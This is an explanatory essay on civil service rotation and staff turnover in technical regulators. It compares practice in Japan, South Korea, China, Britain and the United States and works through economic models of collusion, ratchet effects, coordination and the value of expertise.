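# Civil service rotation and institutional memory in technical regulators

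## How civil services move their staff

Civil service rotation is the practice of moving officials to a different post within the same employer after a set period, by rule or by custom. Japan, South Korea and China all practise it in some form. Other governments, including Britain's, have no such rule, but their officials often change jobs quickly to get better pay or a promotion. Both patterns raise concerns about institutional memory, which is an organisation's usable knowledge of its past decisions, the reasons for them and its methods. Officials who leave a post take with them whatever they did not write down or teach a successor. Supporters of rotation respond that officials who stay too long grow stale or too close to the companies they deal with.

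The disagreement is sharpest over technical regulators, public bodies that must judge specialised evidence in order to license, inspect or sanction. They include bank supervisors, medicines agencies, telecoms authorities, nuclear inspectorates and the bodies that governments have recently set up to test and supervise AI systems. Much of the knowledge an ordinary ministry needs concerns procedure, budgets and the interests of the parties, and an able official can carry that from housing to transport. But a regulator has to decide whether a company's evidence is sound, and the people who produced the evidence usually know the product better than anyone in government does. An inspector who cannot follow a reactor's safety analysis can confirm that the operator submitted one but cannot tell whether it is right, so she has to rely on outside advisers or on the operator.

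Rotation is one kind of staff movement. Turnover is a wider term for the share of a workforce that leaves over a given period, usually a year, for any reason. *Staff turnover in the civil service*, published by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, separates external turnover, when people leave the civil service, from internal turnover, when they move to another department, team or role within it. A team can lose its only expert on bank capital either way, but after an internal move the government still employs her and her old colleagues can call her.

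A secondment is a temporary loan of a worker from one employer to another. Gail Marcus, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was seconded to the Japanese ministry that then regulated nuclear power. She and Michael Marcus, of the US telecoms regulator, later described the ministry's personnel system in a paper cited below. British statistics count secondments between departments as internal turnover, so the figures combine temporary and permanent moves.

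### Japan

Japanese career officials join a ministry from university by competitive examination and normally stay there for decades. *Transforming Japan's Bureaucratic System*, by Yohei Kobayashi and Makoto Tsujiguchi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, puts the average stay in one organisation at 26.7 years, about double the American average of 13.5. Officials take 25.5 years on average to reach a managerial position in a ministry. Only 1 per cent of ministry staff hold a doctorate, against 4 per cent in the United States, and half of the ministries do not distinguish between a bachelor's degree and a doctorate when considering staff for advancement.

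The posts within that long career are short. *Personnel Practices in Japanese Government* (Marcus and Marcus, 1998) described the pattern for the top entry track, the only one that leads to policy-making positions. Its members moved every one, two or three years, and each move was at least nominally a promotion. Someone in the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications could go from radio to the post office to banking to life insurance without changing employer. Everyone who entered in the same year rose at the same pace, and nobody in the track worked under someone who had entered later. When senior posts ran short, the ministry arranged a job for the official in a company or an affiliated body, a practice called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven").

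There were exceptions. The two authors met one career official who had managed radio spectrum for seven years and another who had stayed in data communications policy for ten, both experts in critical areas. They knew of nobody comparable at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which regulated nuclear power. This account rests on what two well-placed visitors saw nearly thirty years ago, not on personnel records. The main features have lasted, however. CSIS still lists lifetime employment, seniority-based pay and a new job every few years as the features of the system, and the government's advisory council on personnel, 人事行政諮問会議 (2025), wrote in its final recommendations that personnel management had presumed long employment and given weight to the year a person entered.

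The timetable for moving officials in Japan is a custom, and the government-wide policy on recruitment and promotion, the Cabinet Secretariat's *採用昇任等基本方針*, sets no period after which an official must move. The cabinet adopted the policy in June 2014, and the National Public Service Act requires every appointing authority to follow it, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's 2020 summary. Under the policy, ministries transferring staff should consider giving them varied work, responding to a wide range of administrative problems and to swings in workload, and preventing the harm that comes from leaving someone in the same post for a long time. The policy does not define that harm. When ministries choose section chiefs, they should also take account of experience on loan to the Cabinet Secretariat, other ministries, embassies, local governments or private firms, so officials who want to rise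 have their own reason to move.

Some Japanese employers specify rotation periods in writing. The 2013 transfer rules for manual and technical workers in the city of Osaka's economic strategy bureau, *経済戦略局技能職員人事異動実施要綱*, make people eligible to move after about five years in one workplace, or about three if they handle cash or deal with contractors or other interested parties. The bureau's stated purpose is to refresh staff and widen their skills, but the shorter period suggests that it also aims to prevent collusion.

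Younger officials increasingly object to the arrangement. *国家公務員を取り巻く状況* (2026), a Cabinet Secretariat briefing on the state of the civil service, includes a government survey that asked officials why they planned to leave. Among under-30s who planned to leave within a few years, 42.0 per cent gave unwanted relocation as a reason, the most common answer, and 41.5 per cent feared that if they stayed they would lose the chance to change jobs later. Respondents could choose several answers, and many rotations do not involve relocation. The fear about changing jobs is more directly related to expertise, because an official who has held eight unrelated posts has learned how her ministry works, which is of little use to any other employer. CSIS reports a similar finding from an earlier survey, in which almost half of respondents in their thirties said their main reason for resigning was that they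 wanted work that builds professional skills.

### South Korea

South Korean ministries rotate staff under a practice they call circular posting (*sunhwan bojik*). The usual complaint is about senior officials. *A Study on Job Rotation in Civil Service* (2008), an article in the journal of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, put the average tenure of officials at director level and above at about one year, far below the figure in major developed countries. The figure is now eighteen years old and covers only those ranks.

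The finance ministry is a more recent example for the middle ranks. Until January 2025, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Briefing on Overhaul of Regular Personnel Transfer Criteria*, its assistant directors had to change divisions, in principle, after three years. They ranked the divisions they wanted, and the divisions picked from among them. A division could keep some people longer in jobs that required expertise. The tax divisions kept a high proportion of their staff this way, which left few openings there for anyone else.

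The ministry then announced a split by seniority. Assistant directors with up to six or seven years of service would rotate every two years among three groups of divisions (budget and tax, policy, and finance and international affairs). Those with longer service would become specialists, and the heads of the ministry's main offices would take turns choosing them. The personnel department said that too many people were competing for the same few divisions and that those who lost out were demoralised. Its reasons had little to do with learning or corruption. A ministry official said that one attraction of the tax divisions was that people could develop expertise there.

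The assistant directors were divided. One wanted juniors to move every two years to gain varied experience, but objected to the ranking of seniors that would result from selection by office heads. The plan closely resembles the one in the 2008 article, which used simple models of job assignment to argue that officials should try various posts early on, find out what they are good at, and then stay in one field for a long time. The government's 2026 specialist reform moves in the same direction.

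*A Study on Job Rotation in Civil Service* traces the short tenures to the rank system. A South Korean official holds a rank, which depends heavily on seniority, and the ministry can place her in any post of that rank. Posts of the same rank differ in prestige and promotion prospects, so there is constant pressure to share out the good ones. A vacancy near the top also sets off a chain of moves below it. Minimum tenure rules limit short tenures without changing the rank system, so for the long run the article recommends position classification, under which the grade belongs to the job and people are hired for a specific job.

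### China

China's rotation rules come from the Communist Party and apply mainly to leading officials: party secretaries, governors, mayors, and the heads of departments and their divisions. Chinese officials call rotation "exchange" (*jiaoliu*), because it may move someone to another region or department, or between party and government. The party's regulations on selecting and appointing leading officials, last revised in 2019, require members of a local leadership to move after ten years in the same post. A term is normally five years, and nobody may be put forward for a third consecutive term in the same position. In practice, many mayors and party secretaries leave before their first term ends.

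The regulations provide for exchanging officials whom the party needs elsewhere or wants to train for higher leadership, who have worked too long in one place or department, or whose relatives there create a conflict of interest. They are more plainly intended than the Japanese policy to prevent corruption and to help the centre keep local leaders from building a power base. To preserve some continuity, they also provide that the party secretary and the head of government in one place should not, as a rule, be transferred away at the same time.

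The ten-year rule applies to leaders, so it does not force ordinary engineers or examiners out of a technical office. The person who signs a decision changes more often than the people who prepare it. In Japan, officials on the policy track rotate from their first year all the way up, which is nearly the reverse of what someone trying to preserve expertise would choose.

### Britain

The British civil service has no general rotation rule. It has an open internal job market in which officials apply for vacancies across government, and a long-standing belief that a good official can run anything. Complaints about the resulting turnover go back at least to the Fulton report of 1968, which objected that "key men rarely stay in one job longer than two or three years". *First degree churn* (Sasse 2019) quotes this line and adds a newer cause, which is that after the government capped pay in 2010,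 officials could get a promotion and a rise only by changing jobs. One official told researchers that after eighteen months in a role he had heard that he should move on or risk being considered a "dud".

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* is the usual reference for British turnover, though its figures are now out of date. In 2019 several departments, including the Treasury, were losing a quarter of their staff each year. The Treasury's welfare policy team had changed almost entirely within three years. The Institute estimated that turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, not counting the damage to projects and policy.

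After publication, the Cabinet Office asked for a correction to the study, which had reported that senior officials stay in post for less than two years on average. The officials *had been* in their current posts for less than two years on average. If every official stays exactly four years and start dates are evenly staggered, the average time served on any given day is two years. If each official is instead equally likely to leave in any month, however long she has served, the average time served equals the average completed stay. An average of just under two years so far is therefore consistent with average completed stays of anywhere from about two years to nearly four. Many of the tenure figures quoted in this debate do not make clear whether they measure time served so far or completed stays.

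The newest figures for senior officials come from the Senior Salaries Review Body (2026), which advises the government on their pay. In 2024–25, senior officials had been in their current roles for a median of 2.7 years, up from 1.9 in 2021–22. The median time was 3.5 years in their pay band and 4.4 years in the senior civil service. By the reasoning above, if the pace of moves held steady, a median of 2.7 years so far would mean that completed stays average between about four and five and a half years. That is longer than the one to three years Marcus and Marcus reported for Japanese career officials, who move on a schedule.

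Since July 2022 the government has expected officials in the two lower senior grades to stay in a post for at least three years, though this is not contractual. The Review Body says the expectation may have contributed to the rise, but still considers turnover too high. It also heard that officials could raise their salaries only by changing roles or leaving, and that some practised "pay tourism", resigning and returning as external candidates, who may negotiate their starting pay. According to *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (Dunton, 2026), the government responded to the report by introducing pay progression for senior officials. If officials move for money, this should reduce turnover, but the change is too recent to judge.

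Turnover across the civil service has varied widely. In 2021/22, 13.6 per cent of officials either left or moved between departments, the highest rate in over a decade. The rate was 12.7 per cent in 2023/24. Departures from government made up 7.5 points of that, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*, which leaves a record 5.2 points for moves between departments. A year later total turnover had dropped to 8.9 per cent. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) attributes most of the fall to fewer transfers between departments and suggests that recruitment freezes were the cause. It warns ministers against taking the fall as proof that the problem is solved, and favours pay progression and minimum service terms as remedies. The Foreign Office, which already uses minimum terms for some roles, has among the lowest turnover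 of any department.

The latest official turnover rate, for 2025–26, is 6.9 per cent, with 3.1 per cent of officials resigning (Markson 2026, *Civil Service Statistics*). This rate counts only people who left the civil service, so it does not continue the series that runs from 13.6 to 8.9.

These rates exclude moves within a department, which the Institute for Government believes far outnumber moves between departments. The government publishes no data on them except a partial count for senior officials. In 2024–25, 10.2 per cent of senior officials left the senior civil service, 3.9 per cent changed department and 3.7 per cent changed role within their department. The Review Body cautions that departments report these role changes differently and that the true figure could be significantly higher.

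### The United States

In the American federal service, an agency advertises a vacancy in a particular occupation, such as nuclear engineering, and hires someone qualified for it. The agency does not move that person on after two years, and she can win promotion without leaving her subject. The South Korean article recommends this system, called position classification.

Marcus and Marcus, comparing the two countries, found that law graduates in Japanese ministries often held positions that in Washington would more likely go to technical specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 1,000 people supporting the regulation of commercial power reactors, while the two nuclear regulatory divisions of the Japanese ministry had under 100. Rotation explains only part of that gap. Japanese regulators also left much of the work to advisory committees and quasi-governmental organisations,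 faced different demands for formal rules and public accountability, and could adopt standards that the Americans had already worked out. A small staff of generalists could manage only because it was able to rely on this outside expertise.

### Post, field and employer tenure

People discussing staff movement often confuse three lengths of time. Post tenure is how long a person stays in one job, field tenure is how long she works in one technical subject across jobs, and employer tenure is how long she works for one organisation. A Japanese official may have 26 years in a ministry and two in her current post, but neither figure is a measure of how much she knows about her current subject, because that depends on the subjects she worked on in earlier posts.

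The best evidence that it matters how far staff move, and not only how often, comes from Japanese local government, which employs more than 80 per cent of the country's public servants. *公務員の人事異動と人材形成* (2023), a case study of transfers among university-educated administrative staff in prefectures, builds on earlier research on graduates in private companies. It found that prefectural officials moved about as often as company graduates, although critics had long blamed the frequency of public-sector transfers. But the officials moved repeatedly between largely unrelated functions, across a far wider range than company staff did. Even those in posts that required strong expertise had very little experience in related work, and whatever expertise they had did not come from their previous jobs.

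If that holds more widely, longer postings alone would add little expertise, and shorter postings within one subject might do little harm. But the study covers general administrators in prefectures, so it is only suggestive for inspectors or examiners in a national regulator.

Marcus and Marcus saw a similar contrast among technically trained officials in the two ministries they knew. Those at the telecoms ministry seemed to stay largely within communications, rotating among broadcasting, mobile radio, spectrum management and fixed networks, so they could spend a long time in the field even though each post was short. Those at the trade ministry might move from nuclear regulation to conventional power, electricity transmission, manufacturing technology or environmental protection. Some returned to nuclear regulation at a higher level after one or two assignments elsewhere. Over a career,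 these returning officials might spend as many years in the nuclear field as a colleague who never left it, but with interruptions during which the science and the plants changed.

The authors thought neither arrangement produced much independent technical judgement. Both ministries expected technical staff to work in an administrative way and to rely on their committees and affiliated organisations. The authors had heard that even the government's nuclear plant inspectors were "not highly technical". They were writing more than a decade before the 2011 Fukushima accident led Japan to create a separate nuclear regulator.

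British figures cover post tenure, at least for senior officials, and some movement between state employers, but they provide almost no information about field tenure. A data specialist who goes from the tax authority to the health department keeps her field, while a policy adviser who makes the same move may be starting again from nothing, yet the statistics record both moves simply as transfers. The figures by profession are a little more informative. Among senior officials in digital, data and technology, 13.9 per cent left the civil service in 2024–25, and the resignation rate was 8.8 per cent, against 3.7 per cent for all senior officials. Among senior clinical staff, the resignation rate was 10.1 per cent, according to the Review Body. People with skills that other employers want are the most likely to leave, and a minimum posting of three years does not stop them from resigning.

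## The case for regular rotation

Moving an official out of a job she has just learned looks wasteful, and this puzzle is the starting point of *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations* (Ickes and Samuelson, 1987). Defenders of rotation accept that the employer loses some skill with each move but believe it gains something more valuable. They offer four explanations of this gain, each of which holds only under conditions that some agencies meet and others do not.

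### Collusion

One danger of a long posting is that the official and a firm may collude. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion in hierarchies helps to explain when this is profitable. In the model, a supervisor watches a worker for an employer, as an inspector watches a firm for the government. The inspector sometimes finds evidence against the firm, which she can hide but cannot invent. When she reports nothing, the government cannot tell whether she found nothing or hid evidence. To get honest reports, it has to pay her at least as much for an adverse finding as the firm would pay her to hide it. If hiding a fault is worth 100 to the firm, the government might have to pay up to 100 for every fault she reports, which few civil services would consider.

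Rotation may be a cheaper way to prevent such collusion. Tirole assumed for simplicity that the inspector and the firm could hold each other to their secret deal. In practice, no court would enforce it, so each has to trust the other, and they do so mainly because they expect to deal again. Itoh (1991), in *Japanese Human Resource Management from the Viewpoint of Incentive Theory*, credits Tirole with the argument that moving staff between work groups discourages such alliances.

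Suppose an inspector finds one fault a year, hiding it is worth 100 to the firm, and she will not take the risk for less than 60. She hides the fault first and the firm pays her afterwards, so each year the firm could keep the 60 and lose all future deals. It will pay only if those deals are worth at least 60 to it, and each is worth 40. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the inspector will still be in her post the next year, the firm can expect nine more deals, worth 360, and it pays. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can expect only one more, worth 40, and it would keep the money. The inspector can foresee this, so she reports the fault. If the chance that she stays is *d* and silence is worth *g*, the largest bribe she can trust the firm to pay is *d* × *g*, which is 90 in the first case and 50 in the second. With these numbers, she will report the fault if the average posting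 is shorter than two and a half years.

In theory, a fixed end date is an even stronger safeguard. If everyone knows that the inspector leaves after her third year, the firm has no reason to pay her in that year, so she has no reason to hide anything. The firm then loses nothing in the third year by cheating her in the second, and the same reasoning rules out a deal in the first. But this argument would make a thirty-year posting as safe as a three-year one, since everyone eventually retires, which is hard to believe. A more modest argument for short terms is that a firm needs time and money to find out whether it can approach an official. If that costs 150 and the deal then brings in 40 a year, the firm needs almost four years to recover its money, so an inspector on a three-year posting is not worth cultivating.

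This assumes that the successor is honest, or at least that the firm has to start again with her. Suppose the inspector has an even chance of moving each year, but her successor sometimes takes over the arrangement, knowing how the firm treated the last inspector. The firm then has a reason to keep the deal going, whoever is in the post. In the example, the deal holds again once the chance that a successor will join it reaches one in five. Rotation therefore achieves little in an office where most people take bribes, and it may spread the habit to other offices. China's rule against moving a party secretary and a head of government together has a drawback, because the one who stays can introduce the newcomer to old arrangements.

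The bargain may also be with the ministry itself. Under *amakudari*, a company could repay a favour years later by hiring a departing official, an arrangement that outlasted any single posting. Marcus and Marcus reported, without offering proof, a belief that ministries had leaked embarrassing information about one electronics company to punish it for refusing to hire former officials. If that belief was right, the company was dealing with an institution, and rotating officials within it would not have changed the relationship.

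Rotation can also disrupt useful cooperation, which depends on trust just as corrupt bargains do. In Itoh's models, rotating people among the tasks of one team helps its members to monitor each other and to penalise those who do not pull their weight, which saves the employer money on incentives. This suggests that an inspector should change the firms she oversees more often than the colleagues she works with. Economists have tested the collusion argument in laboratory bribery games, and American bank regulators have long disagreed about how far to apply it to their examiners.

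### The ratchet effect

Ickes and Samuelson explain the puzzle without reference to corruption. An employer often does not know how much a particular job can produce. If the worker produces a lot, the employer learns that the job is easy and demands more the next year for the same pay. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because the target goes up and does not come down. Workers in productive jobs expect this, so they hold back to make their jobs look harder than they are.

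Regular rotation can help head office learn how much work a desk can handle. Suppose an official on a licensing desk can clear 80 routine files a year comfortably or 120 with extra work, and head office does not know that the desk is an easy one. She values the bonus for clearing 120 files at 10 and avoiding the extra work at 6, so she would come out 4 ahead this year. Next year, head office would treat 120 as normal and pay no bonus for it, so she would be doing the extra work for nothing. Even one more year at the desk would turn her gain of 4 into a loss of 2, so she clears 80 files and does not reveal that she could clear more. If she knows that she will move at the end of the year, she clears 120, takes the bonus and leaves the new target to her successor. The successor accepts the job on terms that reflect the work involved, and head office now knows what the desk can do.

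By the same arithmetic, transfers remove the problem completely only if they come as often as the target revisions. On a three-year posting with targets revised every year, the official would hold back for two years and work hard only in the third. Head office could also remove the problem, with fewer moves, by promising to leave the target alone for three years. But the ratchet effect arises because employers find it hard to keep such promises once they learn how much an official can do.

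Ickes and Samuelson gave planned Soviet enterprises and the American armed forces as examples of organisations that routinely transfer people. They treated transfers as a trade-off in which the employer gains effort but loses job-specific skills, and they worked out when the gain is larger. The case for rotation therefore requires that those skills are easy to replace and that the employer is uncertain about the job rather than the official's ability. If head office learns that an official is unusually able, she can expect harder targets in her next post too, so she still has a reason to hold back.

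A third condition is that the employer measures output and ties pay to it. Japan has moved some way towards this on paper. Under the government's personnel policy for the 2026 fiscal year, *令和８年度における人事管理運営方針*, ministries are to break down each bureau's goals into individual ones, specific enough for managers to judge afterwards whether an official met them. But the number of completed safety reviews is a poor measure of their quality, and paying by that number would cause a regulator worse problems than officials holding back. The argument therefore seems to fit a factory or a routine permit office much better than a body that examines reactors or new medicines.

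### Coordination between units

The coordination argument comes from studies of Japanese manufacturers. Aoki (1986), in *Horizontal vs. Vertical Information Structure of the Firm*, compared two ways of running a company whose workshops depend on each other. In the vertical form, each workshop does a specialised job, reports problems to management and waits for instructions. Management understands the technology but has a limited view of problems on the shop floor and limited power to respond to them. In the horizontal form, the workshops deal with each other directly. They understand the technology less well at first, but they learn by doing and can use what they see on the shop floor.

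A year later, Aoki (1987), in *A New Paradigm of Work Organization*, described how rotation makes the horizontal form possible. One Japanese car factory made 32,100 varieties in three months of 1978, an average of 11 cars of each, which is very hard to plan from the centre. Instead, the assembly line sent order cards a few times a day to the workshops that supplied it, and those workshops sent cards to their own suppliers. This worked only if each workshop could handle surprises without calling in a specialist. Teams, typically seven to fifteen workers, therefore rotated through a cluster of connected jobs, sometimes every few hours, with an experienced worker beside a beginner on the difficult ones. They came to know the whole process, including much that could not easily be written down, and could often see for themselves why defects had increased.

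The Japanese government gives similar reasons for moving officials between ministries. A 1994 cabinet decision, *省庁間人事交流の推進について*, provides that officials expected to form a ministry's future core should, in principle, serve outside it at least twice before becoming division directors, for example in another ministry or an international organisation. Its stated purposes are to improve coordination between ministries and develop people with a broad outlook, and it gives priority to exchanges between ministries that have had none before. The government-wide policy on recruitment and promotion adds the aim of overcoming ministries' habit of working in silos. An official who has worked in a neighbouring division knows what it will object to in a draft rule and whom to call, so she can settle many issues before they reach a minister.

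Marcus and Marcus found that new career officials trained together and formed lasting friendships, so even a junior official had contacts in many parts of the ministry. Between ministries, however, they found that rivalry was, if anything, worse than in Washington. Officials showed more of an "us versus them" attitude towards other agencies than towards the industries they regulated. Most moves took place within a single ministry, and the trust seems not to have extended beyond it. Marcus and Marcus were writing only four years after the cabinet decision, too early to see much effect from it. Still, their account suggests that rotation helps coordination mainly among the units that people rotate through, and that a regulator that wants to work well with a neighbouring agency would have to exchange staff with it.

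In Aoki's formal model, the horizontal form won only if workers learned fast and also understood the technology well from the outset. The form suits continual small changes, but Aoki did not expect it to do better where conditions are steady, or to cope with a drastic shock. It also depends on long employment, since much of what people learn is useful only to their own firm, which has to give them a reason to stay. Itoh (1988), in *Information Structures, Task Structures, and Coordination Systems*, reached the related result that where units coordinate directly with one another, too much specialisation does harm and the firm may do better with generalists.

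The jobs also have to be related. Itoh's 1991 survey of large Japanese companies describes workers moving through a wider range of closely related jobs than their Western counterparts. The prefectural officials in the previous section moved between largely unrelated functions, and working in tourism promotion does not teach an official how sewage inspections work. Garcìa Veiga (2016), in a Spanish summary of Aoki's 1986 article under the same title, also notes that Aoki left open whether the Japanese approach would do as well in high-technology industries, where knowledge goes out of date quickly and formal education counts for more. Many technical regulators oversee such industries. For them, the coordination argument supports moving a bank examiner from credit risk to market risk but gives little support for moving her to agriculture.

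### Fresh eyes, fairness and future leaders

The remaining reasons are those that personnel departments tend to give. Osaka Prefecture's transfer policy for 2026, for instance, lists developing staff, putting people where their abilities are most useful, and enlivening the workplace.

The last argument for rotation is that it brings fresh eyes. An official who has approved the same company's reports for eight years has a stake in having been right, and she may no longer notice assumptions she accepted long ago. A newcomer has no past decisions to defend. She has to ask why things are done as they are, and if the only answer is habit, somebody may change them. But she also has to know enough to recognise a bad answer. An untrained newcomer is likely to accept whatever she reads in the files or hears from the company, and the agency then loses an experienced official without gaining any scrutiny.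 Rotation therefore brings the most useful scrutiny when the newcomer is from the same field, such as an inspector from another region.

Fairness is a reason to rotate even if nobody learns anything. Some posts are pleasant, prestigious or close to home, while others involve angry applicants, long hours or a remote office. If people keep their posts for good, those who were lucky at the start stay lucky, and nobody volunteers for the rest. Taking turns makes the bad posts easier to fill, and Aoki noted that Japanese factory teams shared out their jobs in an egalitarian way. This works only while most people accept their turn. Jiji Press' *Japanese National Govt Workers Cool on Transfers* (2026) reports that, in a National Personnel Authority survey answered by about 100,000 Japanese national officials, 16.1 per cent absolutely did not want to relocate and another 36.5 per cent would prefer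 not to. The 2026 personnel policy still describes relocation as a valuable way to gain experience, but it also tells ministries to take account of childcare and other family circumstances when choosing whom to move. Every such exemption, however reasonable, leaves the unpopular posts to a smaller group.

Training future leaders may be the strongest of these reasons. The head of a ministry has to weigh the claims of divisions that each think their own work is the most important. Marcus and Marcus saw the Japanese system as a way to produce leaders loyal to the whole ministry rather than to one part of its constituency. CSIS describes these leaders as knowing how to make policy, coordinate within government and deal with politicians, skills that take a long time to learn and are hard to recruit from outside.

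Rotation also helps an employer to choose its leaders. An official's results in one post depend partly on her ability and partly on luck, such as a good team or a quiet year. Five successes in different divisions and under different managers are therefore much stronger evidence of ability than one, and an employer that waits for them will make fewer mistakes. Itoh found that large Japanese companies did wait. Most people who joined in the same year advanced together for ten to fifteen years before a minority moved ahead. In four of five Japanese companies with personnel records, between 65 and 100 per cent of an entry group had reached the group's highest rank after fifteen years. At one large American company, 2 of 671 people hired in 1962 had done so after thirteen years. Itoh's evidence is mostly about men in regular jobs at private companies during the high-growth decades, so it shows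 how the system worked at its best, not whether ministries chose well.

The training is worthwhile only if what officials learn in one post is useful in the next and credit for their work follows them. Marcus and Marcus doubted that credit followed them. Managers who would move on before a project produced results had little reason to take a risk that could spoil their next appointment, so they tended to avoid decisions with early risks and late rewards. In a technical regulator, those might include rewriting an outdated safety standard or building a new testing laboratory.

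The leadership argument also applies only to officials who may one day lead. The 1994 cabinet decision covers those whom ministries expect to form their future core. In the late 1990s the posts and telecommunications ministry had more than 200,000 employees, most of whom would never hold a policy-making post, and it recruited about 34 career officials a year for its headquarters. The need to train those recruits does not justify rotating an engineer who inspects transmitters and expects to keep doing so.

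## The case for long-serving specialists

Supporters of keeping officials in one technical field for most of a career can also point to the engineer who inspects transmitters. Her degree did not teach her how the agency's licensing files work, which faults a certain kind of equipment develops with age, or how far to trust a particular manufacturer's test results. She has to learn these things on the job over several years, and she may reasonably decide that the effort is not worthwhile if she expects to be rotated out.

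### Expertise as an investment

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, worked out when an official would make the effort to develop expertise. Much of what she learns, such as an agency's records system and the details of its policies, is worth more inside the government than anywhere else. She must make the effort before she benefits from it. If the government then dismisses her, or uses her knowledge for policies she dislikes, her effort may go unrewarded. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and an official who expects it is less willing to learn.

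In their model, a legislature deals with an official over two periods. In each period it gives her discretion, a range of policies to choose from. The result depends on her choice and on something unpredictable, such as how a new product will behave. If she has made the effort to learn, she can see the unpredictable part before she chooses. Otherwise she has to guess. Some officials, the "zealots", care how the policy turns out, while the "slackers" care only about their material rewards, and the legislature cannot tell them apart. After the first period she can leave for a better-paid job outside or try to stay, and her probability of succeeding if she tries to stay represents job security.

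Slackers never learn, because they always leave for the higher pay. A zealot learns if she expects to use the knowledge for long enough. Suppose the effort of learning is equivalent to a loss of 10 for her, and understanding her subject is worth 6 to her in the first period, which is not enough by itself. In the second period, an expert gets wider discretion, which is worth 12 more to her than leaving the decisions to a successor. She gives up 3 in pay to stay, so her net gain is 9. If she is sure of keeping her job, she expects a total benefit of 15 and learns. If her chance of keeping it is one in three, she expects 6 plus 3, or 9, and does not learn. She breaks even when the chance is four in nine.

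Now suppose the job is secure but the legislature gives her no more discretion than a newcomer would have. Staying might then be worth only 4 more to her than leaving, or 1 after the loss of pay. Even with a job for life she can expect at most 7, so again she does not learn. Gailmard and Patty conclude that an official needs both job security and a say over policy. An agency can also get stuck with neither. Officials who do not expect to stay do not learn, so the legislature gives them little discretion, which gives them even less reason to learn.

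The paper is about dismissal and political patronage, not scheduled rotation, and a rotated official keeps her salary and pension. But most of what she knows about one type of reactor is no longer useful when her ministry moves her to trade policy. If she is sure to be moved after two years, she will lose the use of that knowledge much as she would if she were sure to be dismissed.

The officials who stay and acquire this expertise are the ones with strong views, so the legislature can have what the paper calls "politicized competence" or no competence at all, but not experts who neutrally carry out its wishes. An inspector who makes a career in nuclear safety because she worries about accidents may be stricter than parliament wants, and one who stays because she admires the technology may be more lenient. Where officials' views are too far from its own, or where the work involves little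 uncertainty, the legislature may do better with clerks who come and go. This is probably true of an office that renews passports, but not of a body that reviews reactors or new medicines, which exists because of uncertainty about the product.

The argument also applies only to knowledge that loses some of its value when the official leaves. Specialists in derivatives or machine learning can use their skills in other jobs, so they have good reason to learn even in a short posting, and the regulator's difficulty is getting them to stay.

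Gailmard and Patty's later book, *Learning While Governing*, extended the point that officials learn much of what they need on the job. Tummers (2014) argued in a review of the book that politicians who seek a more obedient civil service by making officials easier to fire, or by narrowing their discretion, assume that officials already have their knowledge and will keep it.

### Judging a company's evidence

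A company knows its product better than the regulator does, and it chooses which results to send. An official can narrow the gap by asking for more data, but she has to know what to ask for. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down. An experienced reviewer notices that a curve is suspiciously smooth, or that a test most applicants run is missing, though she might struggle to write a rule that would have told a beginner to look. Beginners learn this by working through real cases with experienced reviewers, which they cannot do in an office where everyone arrived last year.

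Regulators that hire outside advisers still need long-serving specialists. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires a nuclear regulator to have full-time staff who can either do safety reviews or judge those done by outside experts. In *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, Morimoto and Sawada (2021) compare this rule with the record of the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated Japan's reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident. In the article, first published in Japanese a few months after the accident, they wrote that Japan's advisory committees existed to make up for the agency's lack of expertise.

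Five people headed the agency between January 2001 and August 2011, an average of just over two years each. American commissioners had five-year terms and French commissioners had six-year terms. Sweden's directors stayed for seven years on average, and Finland's could serve until the age of 67. The last four directors of the American regulator's reactor office had each spent three to seven years in the post and more than twenty years in nuclear safety.

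One delay that Morimoto and Sawada criticised was in Japan's rules for a plant losing all power. A Japanese guide revised in 1977 asked designers to consider a blackout of about 30 minutes. The United States began requiring plants to cope with longer ones in 1988. Japanese officials discussed doing the same, but decided that the country's power supply was reliable enough and left further measures to the companies. Morimoto and Sawada thought that a stricter rule might not have prevented the Fukushima accident but could have made the operators' response surer. Short postings do not fully explain the delay, since the agency also had no system for regularly reviewing old rules and no formal way for staff to dissent. But agency heads who leave after two years have little reason to begin a revision that takes four years.

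In July 1992, a safety valve at Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant opened by accident, and the steam broke up insulation that partly blocked the inlet of an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety review had considered that possibility. The head of the Swedish regulator, who had carried out the safety review for the plant's construction, responded by asking the government to have an international panel examine his agency's competence. He sought outside scrutiny, whereas defenders of rotation expect officials to overlook problems with their own past decisions. This is a single case, and he may have been unusual. The panel found that the agency did good work but had not documented many of its procedures, a likely weakness wherever long-time colleagues feel little need to write things down.

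### How long a posting should last

A simple model shows how much a short posting costs. Let *L* be the number of years an official needs to become fully competent and *T* the length of her posting, with *T* at least as long as *L*. If her competence rises evenly from zero, she averages half of full competence while she is learning. Her employer therefore loses *L*/2 years' worth of competent work out of *T*, and her average competence over the whole posting is

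1 − *L*/(2*T*).

If an official's competence rises steadily from zero over a one-year learning period, she averages 50 per cent of full competence over a one-year posting, 75 per cent over two years and 90 per cent over five. If she needs two years to learn and stays for seven, she averages about 86 per cent. If the posting (*T*) is shorter than the learning period (*L*), she never becomes fully competent, and her average is *T*/(2*L*).

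| Years needed to learn | 1-year posting | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 83% | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 13% | 25% | 38% | 60% | 71% | 80% |

If people's start dates are evenly spread, the same figures describe an office on any given day. With a two-year learning period and two-year postings, nobody in the office is fully competent. With seven-year postings, five people in seven are, so each beginner has colleagues who can teach her. The benefit of longer postings shrinks quickly: moving from two years to three adds 17 points to average competence, while moving from seven to ten adds only 4. The model is a strong argument against two-year postings in a difficult subject, but it gives only weak support for keeping people at the same desk for life.

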